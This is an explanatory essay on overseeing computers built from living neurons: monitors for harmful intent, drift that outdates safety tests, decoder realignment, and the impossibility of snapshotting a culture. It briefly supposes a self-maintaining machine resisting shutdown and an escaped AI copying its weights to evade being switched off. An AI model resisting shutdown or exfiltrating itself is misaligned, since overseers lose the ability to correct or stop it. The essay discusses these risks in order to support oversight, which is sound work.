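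Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted these terms to currents measured at fixed voltages. The equation then predicted the shape of a freely moving spike and a speed of 18.8 metres per second, close to the 21.2 they measured. Biologists later found the channels. More than seventy years after the original experiment, the biophysical model in the retinal study uses equations of the same family for a different kind of animal, so this mechanism has held up well outside that experiment.

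The explanation succeeded because Hodgkin and Huxley could isolate one part, control it precisely and test a prediction. But it covers only one cell's membrane and gives little insight into what a network of such cells computes. Working out what even a single neuron computes takes further work. Patel and colleagues report that reproducing the input-output behaviour of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, required an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers. Without the effects of NMDA receptors, one hidden layer was enough.

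Scientists have also explained some circuits. In fruit flies, a ring of neurons holds a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns, like a compass needle, and researchers have shifted the patch with light. They knew the circuit's layout and had a good idea of its purpose. An overseer of a trained culture has neither advantage, though a simple task with few inputs would be a sensible place to start.

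### Monitoring for harmful intent

Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a system is safe. *The Geometry of Concepts* gives this as a reason to study the internals of language models, since an apparently harmless answer might be deceptive. Engineers can train a probe to look for harmful intent by collecting examples. People write dangerous and innocent requests, or set up situations in which a model lies, and the probe learns what differs inside the model. Such probes make mistakes, but the concept they look for is labelled and appears in an enormous amount of the model's training text.

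Nobody has such examples for a culture. The *Pong* cultures received pulses that depended on a ball's position, and nothing in their history linked any activity to hurting someone. An unsupervised method might still find a recurring pattern, but someone would have to work out what it meant. Freeman and colleagues could name their features only by comparing them with the stripes on the screen. Ba notes that such methods usually need a person to label what they find, and asks whether the results are "really the ground-truth components". A person would also have to label a feature for harmful intent, and no one knows when that label would apply.

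A monitor could still detect several useful things:

- seizure-like activity, which has a recognisable electrical pattern
- activity unlike anything recorded during normal operation
- activity that has often preceded a particular bad outcome, such as a robot arm hitting an obstacle

The last of these is a prediction about collisions, and engineers could train a model to make it using records of when collisions happened. The model would work equally well whether the culture was pursuing a collision, failing to avoid one or producing noise. This is probably enough for present systems, because there is no evidence that a culture intends anything.

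Rare harms would still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one action in 10,000 causes harm, and that a monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 530 would be genuine. Software monitors have the same problem, but developers can rerun a flagged case and examine it more closely, whereas the tissue's state will already have changed.

If a much larger living network did form intentions, a monitor that raised no alarm would give little reassurance. The relevant cells might be out of its range, and a detector trained on accidents might not respond to a deliberate plan. Engineers would do better to put their first safeguard after the decoder, where every command is a number that software can check against fixed limits before a machine acts on it. Nobody has to understand the tissue to run this check, but it covers only harms that are recognisable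 in a single command or a short sequence.

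## Change in the network after training

When a developer approves a language model for release, the approval applies to a particular file of weights. Testers examined those weights, which stay the same while people use the model. Anyone with the file can check this by computing a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if a single number in the file did. New users and tools can still bring out behaviour that no test covered, but if the model behaves differently next month, the cause must lie outside the weights.

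Engineers cannot stop a living network from changing after training. They can hold the encoder and decoder fixed, but the neurons between them keep firing, rebuilding their connections and ageing, even without input. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *An extremely rich repertoire of bursting patterns*, followed 58 cultures through their first five weeks and saw dense ones start to fire in bursts as they developed. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, give organoid lifespans from about 100 days to 15 months or more, and note that tissue without a blood supply eventually starts to die.

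A test result could still be useful for a while if the changes are slow enough. How long it stays useful depends on how fast the connections change and how much those changes affect the network's responses.

### Synapses that change without input

A synapse is the junction through which one neuron signals to another. Minerbi, Kahana and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity*, watched individual synapses in cultures of rat cortical neurons for days. They gave a few neurons in each dish a glowing version of a protein found on the receiving side of a synapse, so a brighter spot meant a larger and probably stronger synapse. They photographed the spots through a microscope every half hour while 59 electrodes recorded the culture's activity.

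Once activity had settled, the overall spread of synapse sizes stayed nearly constant for days, but the individual synapses did not. Large ones tended to shrink and small ones to grow, with a good deal of randomness on top. To measure the reshuffling, the team ranked each neuron's synapses by size at the start and again later. Their measure amounts to

M = (2/n²) Σ |r(t) − r(0)|

where n is the number of synapses and r is a synapse's rank. M is 0 if the order hasn't changed and about 0.67 if the later order is unrelated to the original one.

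The team then silenced the cultures with tetrodotoxin. The connections kept changing, at about half the earlier rate. Dead, chemically fixed neurons showed practically no change under the same microscope, so imaging errors don't explain the result. Silencing is the closest an engineer could come to keeping a living culture's connections constant, but it only slows the changes, and a silenced culture can't compute anything.

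Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, asked how much of the change in synapse size comes from activity. They looked for pairs of synapses linking the same two neurons, which should have had almost the same history of signals. If that history determined size, each pair should grow and shrink together. Their size changes were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.17 over two days, compared with 0.06 for synapses from different sending neurons. After further experiments, they attributed about 40% of the change to each synapse's own history of activity, 10% to processes affecting the whole cell and 50% to spontaneous processes within single synapses.

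Over 48 hours, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size, compared with an average change of about 33% from stimulation designed to strengthen synapses in slices of brain tissue. With activity blocked, the gap was still 23% to 24%. Therefore, someone who had a log of every pulse that entered a culture, and knew exactly how the pulses affected the cells, still couldn't explain about half of the change in its synapses.

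*Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process*, a 2014 paper from Noam Ziv's work with Naama Brenner, explains how a stable population can consist of unstable members. It describes a synapse's size x as a random process:

x(t+1) = ε(t) x(t) + η(t)

Here ε is a random multiplier that averages slightly less than 1, and η is a small random addition. Large synapses tend to shrink because the multiplication usually removes more than the addition restores, while small ones tend to grow. The distribution of sizes eventually becomes steady, although each synapse keeps changing. The equation can predict this distribution but not the size of a particular synapse next week.

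*Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses* (Rubinski and Ziv, 2015) reports a similar pattern in synapses that suppress firing. These measurements all come from rat neurons in culture, mostly young ones, and Minerbi and colleagues warn against taking their exact rates too literally. Human cultures may change faster or slower. However, Dvorkin and Ziv cite measurements from adult mice in which synapses fluctuate at least as much as those in a dish.

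### From synapses to responses

In cultures used as reservoirs, changes in synapses evidently soon alter what the network does, even though many small changes could cancel out. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise stimulation patterns from a culture's responses in one session. The classifier was less accurate on the same culture on later days. *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports a similar decline for patterns shaped like the digits on a clock, although accuracy stayed above the 12% expected from guessing.

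The change can also be much faster. In *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026), the best cultures classified patterns of light with nearly 95% accuracy for about two hours. Accuracy then fell as the cultures' activity moved away from the state it was in when the experimenters trained the readout. The paper lists synaptic fatigue, plasticity, changes in ion channels and damage from overexcitation as possible causes. The results of a test on that system might therefore no longer hold a few hours later.

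Neuroscientists have measured drift in more detail in living animals. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run through a virtual T-shaped maze and turn left or right depending on the colour of the walls at the start. For about a month, they followed the same neurons in the parietal cortex, which the mice needed for the task. On any one day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about which way the mouse should turn. Only about 2% of those neurons did so on every day that the team could identify them, though the mice performed well throughout.

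In the olfactory cortex, drift was nearly complete within a month. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, implanted electrodes in mice and presented the same odours every eight days. Fewer than 3% of neurons responded in the same way throughout. A classifier trained on the first day performed close to chance after 32 days, but one trained and tested on the same day worked almost as well on the last day as on the first. The neurons still carried information about the odours, but in a different code. Pairing an odour with an electric shock did not stabilise the code, although the mice continued to flee from that odour.

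Drift isn't universal, even within one part of the brain. *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex* reports that neurons in mice responded consistently to moving stripes for weeks, but many of the same neurons changed their responses to a film. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found fairly stable responses over months in the region that passes smell signals to the olfactory cortex. Use also affects the rate of drift. Schoonover and colleagues found that daily exposure to an odour cut drift by more than half, but only while the exposure continued. In the hippocampus, by contrast, recent studies cited in *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* found that experience made responses less stable. Operators of a living computer therefore can't assume that either regular use or rest will keep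 it stable.

### The 2006 search for plasticity

Spontaneous change also makes it difficult to show that training worked. A culture that responds differently after an hour of stimulation might have changed without it. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, designed their experiments to address this problem. Several groups had reported lasting changes in cultures after strong stimulation, and the team wanted to reproduce the effect reliably so they could build on it. They ran 112 experiments on 18 rat cultures, after checking that the cells fired normally and reacted to drugs as expected.

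They recorded each culture for two hours before the stimulation that was meant to change it, and treated the two hours separately. If N is the number of bursts in an hour, the change after stimulation and the spontaneous change are

Δ(stimulated) = |N(after) − N(hour before)|

Δ(spontaneous) = |N(hour before) − N(two hours before)|

The stimulation had an effect only if Δ(stimulated) was reliably larger. It was significantly larger in one of 28 experiments with strong pulses to several electrodes. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two such results. The culture in that experiment burst less often afterwards, whereas an earlier study had found more bursting.

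Another set of experiments tested whether repeated pulses at one electrode would change how the whole culture responded to single pulses elsewhere. Afterward, responses to some electrodes were stronger across the array and responses to others were weaker, much as an earlier group had reported, but the team found equally large differences between the two hours before stimulation. These differences came from bursts. A test pulse normally set off 10 to 100 spikes across the array, but the count could exceed 500 if the pulse triggered a burst. One extra burst in about twenty trials was enough to make an electrode's connections appear stronger.

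Only one protocol of about a dozen produced a change larger than drift. It paired pulses at two electrodes, one always shortly before the other. Afterwards, responses to the leading electrode were slightly stronger and responses to the trailing one slightly weaker, as spike-timing-dependent plasticity would predict. The original paper suggested that controlling bursts was the key to plasticity. The successful protocol used extra magnesium, but the abstract says that the team suppressed bursts with background stimulation. Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2007), in *Correction*, explained that they had confused the codes for two datasets, and they withdrew the paragraph that drew a lesson about background stimulation.

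The corrected result is harder to interpret. Magnesium reduces bursting by partly blocking NMDA receptors, but spike-timing-dependent plasticity needs those receptors. The significance test (p < 0.001) also counted 167 pairs of electrodes as independent observations, although they came from eight experiments on four cultures. The effect may be real, but one small positive result is weak evidence for it.

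Wagenaar and colleagues left open the possibility that cultures can learn. They suggested that constant bursting might erase changes, that the synapses might already be as strong as they could get, or that the cells might need chemical signals they would receive in a brain. They also used simple protocols and did not repeat Shahaf and Marom's closed-loop experiment. But their result does undermine before-and-after comparisons that don't measure how much the culture changes by itself.

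Later work has not settled whether cultures learn. *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity*, a 2015 review of twenty years of such experiments, calls the question controversial, partly because the cultures' behaviour is always changing. *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts*, from 2022, reports groups of neurons whose firing rate rose by 217% in the hour after training and whose responses then held steady for four hours. However, the team checked the responses every half hour with the training stimulus. These checks may have renewed the change, so the experiment doesn't show how long it would have lasted without them.

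The *Pong* and pole-balancing experiments compared groups of sessions with different feedback, and only one kind of feedback led to improvement. Ordinary drift can't easily explain this difference because it should affect every group. But drift may account for some of the trend in the navigation study by Zhou and colleagues, which lacked a control with unrelated feedback.

### An expiry date for a safety test

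If a network changes at a known rate, an engineer can estimate how long a test result remains useful. Suppose the engineer sends a culture the same set of pulses every day and records the average response at each electrode. Call the resulting table a response map. Assume that maps from consecutive days have a correlation of 0.98, and that drift is first-order, meaning that the correlation with the original map falls by the same proportion every day. After n days, the correlation is

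ρ(n) = 0.98ⁿ

which is about 0.50 after 34 days. The 0.98 is an assumed figure for illustration and does not come from any culture.

The engineer also needs to know how much change the safety test can tolerate. Suppose that in trials the decoder and its monitor worked properly as long as the correlation with the original map stayed above 0.9. The test then expires after

n = ln 0.9 / ln 0.98 ≈ 5 days

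The date is sensitive to the assumed rate. With a daily correlation of 0.99, the test result would stay valid for about ten days, and with 0.95, for only about two days. A small error in measuring the rate could make the engineer trust an outdated result for a week.

The mouse data offer a rough check on the assumption of first-order drift. Schoonover and colleagues report R², the share of variation in one day's responses that another day's responses account for. It was 0.94 within a day, less than 1 because neurons vary from trial to trial. A first-order curve drawn through that figure and the one for eight days gives these predictions for the rest:

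| Days apart | Measured R² | First-order prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.52 | used to fit the curve |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

The curve fits fairly well. If R² is the square of the correlation, the curve implies a daily correlation of about 0.96, which would halve the similarity in about 19 days. That rate applies to odour responses in living mice, but the cultures in *Computing with Living Neurons* changed within hours.

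An expiry date calculated this way is at best an upper limit. Something may change the network suddenly, as happened when activity rose for a day or two after Minerbi and colleagues began slowly replacing the fluid over their cultures. An average correlation can stay high even if one rare and dangerous response changes completely. Sending the pulses every day may also alter the culture.

### Realigning the decoder

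Drift in single cells might matter less than it seems. Driscoll and colleagues found that a fixed readout of many neurons could still extract information about the task for more than a week, although the most informative individual neurons kept changing. Different sets of connections can evidently also produce much the same overall activity. In *Long-term Relationships between Cholinergic Tone, Synchronous Bursting and Synaptic Remodeling*, a drug disrupted bursting in cultured rat neurons and enlarged their synapses. After about 40 hours, with the drug still present, bursting had returned to its earlier level, but the synapses were still enlarged.

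If the overall structure survives, software can learn how it has moved and correct for the change. Gallego, Perich and colleagues did this in 2020 with monkeys that had learned to reach for targets. For each day, they reduced the activity of the recorded neurons to a few patterns shared by many cells. This gave a table L with one row for each moment of the task and one column for each pattern. A method called canonical correlation analysis then found two sets of weights, A₀ for the first day and Aₜ for a later one, that made the columns of

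L₀A₀ and LₜAₜ

correlate as strongly as possible. Multiplying LₜAₜ by the inverse of A₀ translates the later activity into the first day's patterns, which the original decoder can read. With this correction, the team could reliably decode the monkeys' movements over as long as two years. Fixed decoders that read the neurons directly became much worse.

Gallego and colleagues could line up the rows because the monkeys made the same reaches every day. The method also requires the relations between patterns to persist, but Schoonover and colleagues found that in the olfactory cortex, the similarities between responses to different odours gradually changed too. No single translation could then restore the old code for every odour, so a decoder would need new labelled examples of each.

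Cultures have given less encouraging results so far. *Computing with Living Neurons* reports that a technique for controlling chaotic systems improved accuracy after it first declined. The benefit faded after about six hours, as the cultures gradually stopped responding to rapid flashes of light. The paper attributes this to biological failures that an algorithm can't fix.

Repeated correction may also cause forgetting. *Material-Timescale Matching in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks for Continual Myoelectric Decoding* (2026) studied artificial networks that identify movements from electrical signals in muscles. These signals vary between sessions as electrodes shift and muscles tire. The version that regained the most accuracy on the current session after retraining also forgot the most about earlier ones. A decoder for living tissue might likewise stop recognising a state that the tissue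 later returns to.

### Whether a realigned monitor still measures the same thing

Engineers can check a realigned cursor decoder by seeing whether the cursor goes where it should. A realigned safety monitor is harder to check because the events it looks for are rare. Suppose an engineer trains a monitor to recognise activity that precedes collisions of a robot arm, then realigns it a month later using recordings of ordinary, safe movements. The recordings show how the activity behind safe movements has changed, but they may contain no information about the activity that precedes collisions, which could have changed differently. The monitor could therefore miss a collision even if it performs perfectly on every available recording.

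The engineer could fix this by provoking new collisions in a simulator and including them in the realignment. That works for harms that someone can stage and label, but nobody knows how to label deceptive intent in living tissue.

Frequent realignment can also conceal slow change. If software compares each day only with the day before, a network with a daily correlation of 0.98 passes every time, although after 34 days only half of the original similarity remains. A better procedure would keep the first day's map as a permanent reference and limit the total correction allowed before the engineer has to repeat the full safety test. Otherwise, the monitor would keep adapting even after the network's behaviour had become quite different from what people approved.

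Software agents that learn during use raise some of the same problems. An agent may store notes about earlier tasks and consult them later, or its developer may keep training it on recent conversations. Approval of the original weights then becomes less and less useful for predicting what the agent will do. Animals are better than software at keeping old skills while learning new ones. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) compares artificial networks, which can lose old skills as they learn new ones, with brains, whose responses to familiar tasks drift while performance remains stable. Present organoids should not be expected to match this stability, since the ones trained to balance a pole lost the skill within 45 minutes.

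Software also changes, but its developer can turn learning off, compare the notes or weights before and after an update, and go back to the earlier version if a test fails. A regulator could require a new test after each update. Living tissue changes without separate updates, so the rule would have to base testing on elapsed time and measured drift, even for a machine that nobody had used since the last test.

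## Saving, copying and restoring a living network

If an update makes a language model worse, its developer can go back to the earlier weights. Nobody can do this with a trained culture, but researchers have partial substitutes: keeping recordings, growing new tissue from the same cells, mapping the wiring under a microscope, or freezing the network. Nobody has yet shown that any of these brings back a trained culture or organoid with its training intact.

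### What saved weights make possible

Saved weights are a snapshot from which people can restore or copy a system. The most familiar use is rollback, which makes risky changes safer to try because the developer can undo them. Developers also save many versions during training and can later ask each one the same questions to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared.

Copies make it practical to look for rare failures. If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent tests is

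1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases, testers need about 30,000 tests. The handwritten-digit task took eleven seconds an image, so testing one culture on 30,000 images would take almost four days, and the network might change noticeably in that time. If engineers could make a thousand copies of the culture, testing them in parallel would take five and a half minutes.

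After an accident, investigators can reload a software model as it was just beforehand, give it the same inputs, then change one input at a time until the accident no longer happens. For an agent, they also need its notes and recent messages, but those are files too. A developer can also give an outside auditor a copy of the model, or access to one. The auditor can then delete parts of the copy or retrain it without affecting the version customers use.

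For a living network, θ, the state of the tissue, is missing in every case. The CL1's log contains the pulses and the detected spikes, so investigators could replay the inputs exactly, but only into tissue that has changed since the accident. A snapshot would also let experimenters restore the untrained culture, which they need to tell whether the neurons or the software learned.

### Mortal computation

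In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, named this problem "mortal computation". The learned values work only on the hardware that learned them, so the knowledge is lost when that hardware fails. Hinton calls ordinary software "immortal". As quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), he says "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies", because people can run the same program or weights on another machine.

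Engineers might accept this to save energy. As *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a chip can be more efficient if it uses its own physics to compute instead of imitating the computation digitally. But manufacturing leaves small differences between such chips. A learning algorithm can work around one chip's quirks, but what it learns then depends on them.

*Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* traces the difference to the instruction set, the list of operations that every processor in a family must carry out in the same way. A program written for that list runs on any chip that follows it. Cultures have no instruction set. The CL1's interface standardises how programs send pulses and receive spikes, but the same pulses produce different spikes in different cultures.

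Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston turned the idea into a research programme in *Mortal Computation* (2023). They argue that engineers may need to consider mortal computation to achieve artificial general intelligence, though not necessarily abandon immortal computation. Talavera and Ulmann, who suggest organoids as a possible material, describe the proposed machines as organising themselves and keeping their internal conditions stable, much as an organism does. Alignment researchers have reason to be wary of this, because a machine that works to keep itself running might also resist being switched off. No current organoid could do so, because each depends on pumps and technicians to stay alive.

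*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) connects mortality with learning during use, and living networks also learn while they are being used. However, the paper's network is a simulation, which is as easy to copy as any other program, so learning during use doesn't by itself make a system mortal.

Living tissue is also more limited than hardware that is mortal in Hinton's sense. If engineers can read and set the values in an analogue chip, they can save them and later load them back into the same chip, even though the values would be useless elsewhere. They can't do this with a living culture.

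Hinton suggested distillation as a way to pass on what a mortal network has learned. Engineers train a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on a set of examples, including the probabilities it assigned to wrong answers. The second network may use a different mechanism to produce those outputs, so it may behave differently on other inputs. Distilling a culture into software produces a surrogate model. Distilling it into another culture would depend on feedback, which so far hasn't reliably produced lasting learning.

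### Recordings and regrown tissue

Recording a network's activity is the cheapest substitute for copying it, and does the tissue no harm. Sixty electrodes at 25,000 samples a second, with two bytes a sample, produce about 260 gigabytes a day, so a month of raw voltages fits on one large hard drive. Investigators can use the recording to establish what went into the culture and what came out, but not what the culture would have done with a different input. A surrogate model can predict this, but nobody can check the prediction against the culture as it was at the time of the recording.

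Technicians can also grow new neurons from the same line of stem cells. Apart from occasional mutations, the new tissue will have the same genome as the old. But it won't have what the old tissue learned, because training doesn't change a culture's DNA sequence.

Growing the tissue can be cheap. Talavera and Ulmann cite figures of well under one euro to produce an organoid of about 100,000 cells and less than another euro to maintain it for a year, though these presumably exclude most of the labour and equipment. The greater drawback is the time it takes. In *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification*, Stokes, Mojica-Perez and colleagues (2026) moved their organoids onto electrodes after 90 days and report activity from week 18 onwards. On a similar schedule, an operator starting from stem cells would wait about four months for a replacement and then have to train it.

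Training a replacement network is workable for today's tasks because it takes minutes or hours. It resembles retraining a software model from a different random starting point. The new network does the same job, but its connections will be different and its rare failures may be too.

### Maps of the wiring

Electron microscopes can show the connections themselves. Technicians first fix the tissue with chemicals that lock its proteins in place, stain it with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. Software then traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The map of an adult fruit fly's brain published in 2024 covers about 139,000 neurons and took about 33 person-years to correct. A CL1 culture has nearly six times as many neurons, so correcting its map at the same rate would take about 190 person-years, though better tracing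 software should reduce this a lot.

Expansion microscopy is an alternative. Technicians fill the fixed tissue with a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart, so an ordinary light microscope can distinguish details that were too close together. They can also label particular proteins, which helps identify the type of each synapse.

Both methods kill the tissue, so researchers can map a culture only once and can't compare its wiring before and after training. After an accident, they would have to use one of the methods quickly, before drift altered the synapses.

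A map of connections would be much more useful if it indicated their strength. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* describes recordings from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex. The team measured how strongly one neuron affected the other, then examined all the apparent contacts between them under an electron microscope. Strength increased linearly with synapse size. *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus* reports a similar relationship in living animals, where larger contacts also tended to last longer. A map could therefore supply approximate connection strengths, if the same relationship holds in cultures grown from human stem cells.

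### The worm whose wiring was already known

The best test of what a wiring map can predict comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals actually travel. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds with a focused beam of light and filmed the calcium signals of the others. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. In 1,310 of those pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to count as functionally connected to the first.

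The team compared the results with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. They set the strength of each connection from the anatomy and used gene activity to guess whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. Pairs with a large predicted response tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, the agreement (R²) was below zero, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Fitting the strengths and signs to the measurements improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

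Some of the missing signals don't use synapses. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. In mutant worms that can't release them normally, the measurements matched the wiring somewhat better. Neuropeptides can also reverse the apparent effect of a connection. Based on its glutamate signalling, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD should inhibit its neighbour AIY, but AFD excites AIY through a peptide. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* maps this "wireless" network, most of which would be invisible to an electron microscope, and describes it as densely connected.

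The same Princeton group then produced a result that favours wiring maps. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model in which the neurons' activity x changes according to

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + input + noise

where the table A may contain a non-zero strength only where the worm has a synapse. The team fitted those strengths to the recordings and tested the model on worms it had left out. The model predicted responses 92% as well as the worms' own reproducibility would allow. A model with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections that the worm doesn't have brought no improvement. Many responses between unconnected neurons could therefore have travelled through several synapses in a row.

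Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who was not involved in the work, says in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that it could be a significant advance, but that the model doesn't make clear where the causal effects come from. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, acknowledges that wireless signals may be very important for particular connections, even if they account for a small share overall.

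The successful model needed both the map and the stimulation data, which would be difficult to obtain for a living computer. The team could pool up to 75 hours of recordings because the worms were genetically identical and have nearly the same wiring, but every culture is wired differently. Collecting similar data from a single CL1 culture, at one neuron every 30 seconds, would take about 278 days, and the neurons live for six months at most. The CL1 also cannot activate one chosen neuron at a time.

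### Combining a map with partial recordings

Recording a small sample of neurons may be enough if the wiring is known. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this with pairs of simulated networks. One, the teacher, stood in for real tissue. The other, the student, had the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. In a simplified form, each neuron's activity r follows

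rᵢ(t+1) = φ(gᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ(t) + bᵢ)

where W is the wiring, g is how sensitive a neuron is, b is its tendency to fire without input, and φ is a curve that limits its activity. The student knew W and had to find g and b by matching the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons.

The student could then predict the neurons it had never observed, well above chance. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. Without the wiring, the student failed to predict the unobserved neurons because there were far more unknowns. A network of 800,000 neurons has 640 billion possible connections, but only 1.6 million values of g and b.

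If a culture's activity consists mostly of a few repeated patterns, as bursting might suggest, a modest number of electrodes could be enough. That would be a big improvement on inferring a culture's workings from recordings alone. But the student had perfect knowledge of the wiring, and its neurons obeyed the same equations as the teacher's. A microscope gives only estimates of connection strengths, and real neurons follow no such simple rule. Prediction "well above chance" is also much less accurate than a copy would need to be, particularly for the rare responses that concern an overseer. Recordings are still necessary. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a preprint of the same work, finds that wiring alone often leaves the activity undetermined.

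Knowing what a circuit is for can replace some of the recordings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used the wiring of the motion-detecting part of a fly's brain to build a simulation. They adjusted the neurons' unknown properties until the simulated circuit could detect motion in videos, and the simulated neurons then behaved much as real ones had in earlier experiments. An overseer should hesitate to use this method on a trained culture, because it estimates the unknown properties by assuming that the network does its intended job, which is what the overseer wants to check.

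Even a perfect map of a living network could not be used to restore it in a dish, because nobody can arrange new neurons to match the map. At most, the map could be used to build a software simulation of the original network, which no longer exists.

### Freezing and thawing

Freezing is the only substitute that might keep the network itself. Ice crystals are the main danger because they tear cells and pull connections apart. Protective chemicals reduce the damage, and two groups used them in 2024 to freeze brain organoids slowly. According to the review *Current State and Challenges of Tissue and Organ Cryopreservation in Biobanking*, one group's mixture preserved both the arrangement of the cells and their activity. The other group, in *Reliability of high-quantity human brain organoids for modeling microcephaly, glioma invasion*, kept organoids in liquid nitrogen for three months. These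 looked slightly deformed two days after thawing, but after twelve days of regrowth they resembled organoids that had never been frozen. However, they were frozen at only 18 days old, when they consisted mainly of cells that had not yet become neurons, so they had hardly any network to preserve.

Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the water with protective chemicals and cooling the tissue so fast that the rest turns to glass. Stokes and colleagues adapted a method that fertility clinics use for eggs and embryos. They vitrified human cortical organoids at 20 days old, warmed them a day later and let them mature. Months afterwards, the organoids had about as many active electrodes as untreated ones, and fired and burst at similar rates. The samples were small, and one comparison of single cells used four neurons from vitrified organoids and ten from controls, so the study could have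 missed modest differences.

Those organoids also formed most of their connections after warming. The experiment shows that vitrified tissue can still grow a working network, which is useful for storing spare tissue, but not that an existing network would survive. Older tissue may also be harder to preserve. One batch, vitrified at 35 days and stored for over a year, was smaller than controls and had more dying cells, though Stokes and colleagues think the most likely explanation is variation between batches.

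In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) tested tissue whose connections had already formed. They cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the brains of adult mice, soaked them in rising concentrations of protective chemicals, and cooled them to −196°C at an estimated 130 degrees a second. After up to a week in storage, they warmed the slices at an estimated 80 degrees a second and washed the chemicals out.

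The vitrified slices recovered much of their function. Cells fired, synapses passed signals, and spontaneous signals arrived at the usual rate. The slices used 24% less oxygen than fresh ones, and nearly all of that drop was attributable to the chemicals rather than the cold. Neurons in one area needed more current to fire. The team also tested long-term potentiation, the lasting increase in a connection's strength after rapid stimulation, which neuroscientists regard as one basis of memory. At one well-studied connection, responses grew to 138% of their earlier size in vitrified slices and 158% in controls. With seven slices in one group and eight in the other, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.072), but it could still be real. At another connection, the increase was larger in vitrified slices.

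Whole brains were much harder, with about one attempt in three producing tissue fit to test. The team excluded the failures from its measurements, so the results reflect the best cases. Slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours even without freezing, so the team had no time to look for delayed damage.

### Whether anything learned survives

None of these studies tested whether thawed tissue still responded in a way it had learned before freezing. German and colleagues strengthened connections after warming, which showed that the tissue could still change, but not that it had kept earlier changes. They argue that vitrification probably doesn't distort synaptic strengths, because the balance between excitation and inhibition was normal afterwards. But that balance is an average, and it could stay the same even if every synapse changed strength.

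In 2015, Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that young roundworms exposed to a particular smell still showed the learned response after vitrification and revival. This makes it plausible that learning can survive as physical structure. However, a worm is easy to cool evenly because it is tiny, and its genes largely fix the wiring of its few hundred neurons.

A simple experiment could test whether vitrification preserves a cultured network. Experimenters would measure each culture's response map, vitrify half the cultures, keep the others warm and then measure all of them again. If vitrification works, the vitrified cultures should match their earlier maps at least as well as the warm ones do, and perhaps better, because their networks should not drift while vitrified. Testing whether a learned skill survives would be harder, because experimenters would first need a skill that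 lasts longer than pole-balancing did in organoids.

The chip would be another obstacle. A CL1's neurons grow attached to it, and scraping them off would break their connections, so an engineer would have to cool and warm the chip along with the cells, fast enough to avoid ice and evenly enough to avoid cracks.

Successful freezing would still be a pause and not a snapshot. An operator can't keep the approved version of a network in the freezer and go on using it, because there is only one. Once thawed, the network starts changing again, and nobody can return it to the frozen state. The table shows how far each substitute would support the uses of saved weights:

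| Use | Recording | Regrown tissue | Wiring map | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | No | Only to an untrained network | No | No |
| Comparing versions | Behaviour only | No | No, since each culture yields one map | No |
| Parallel tests | No | On different networks | In simulation, if accurate | No |
| Investigating an accident | Inputs and detected activity | No | Wiring at the time of death | Keeps the tissue for later, if its state survives |
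| Outside audit | Behaviour only | Training procedure only | Wiring only | Owner could ship the network to an auditor |

### The safety of a network that nobody can copy

The lack of snapshots also has advantages, because a culture has no file to steal or send elsewhere. By contrast, a thief who obtains a language model's weights has the whole model and can train away its safeguards. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might also copy its weights to other computers, and switching off the original would then achieve little.

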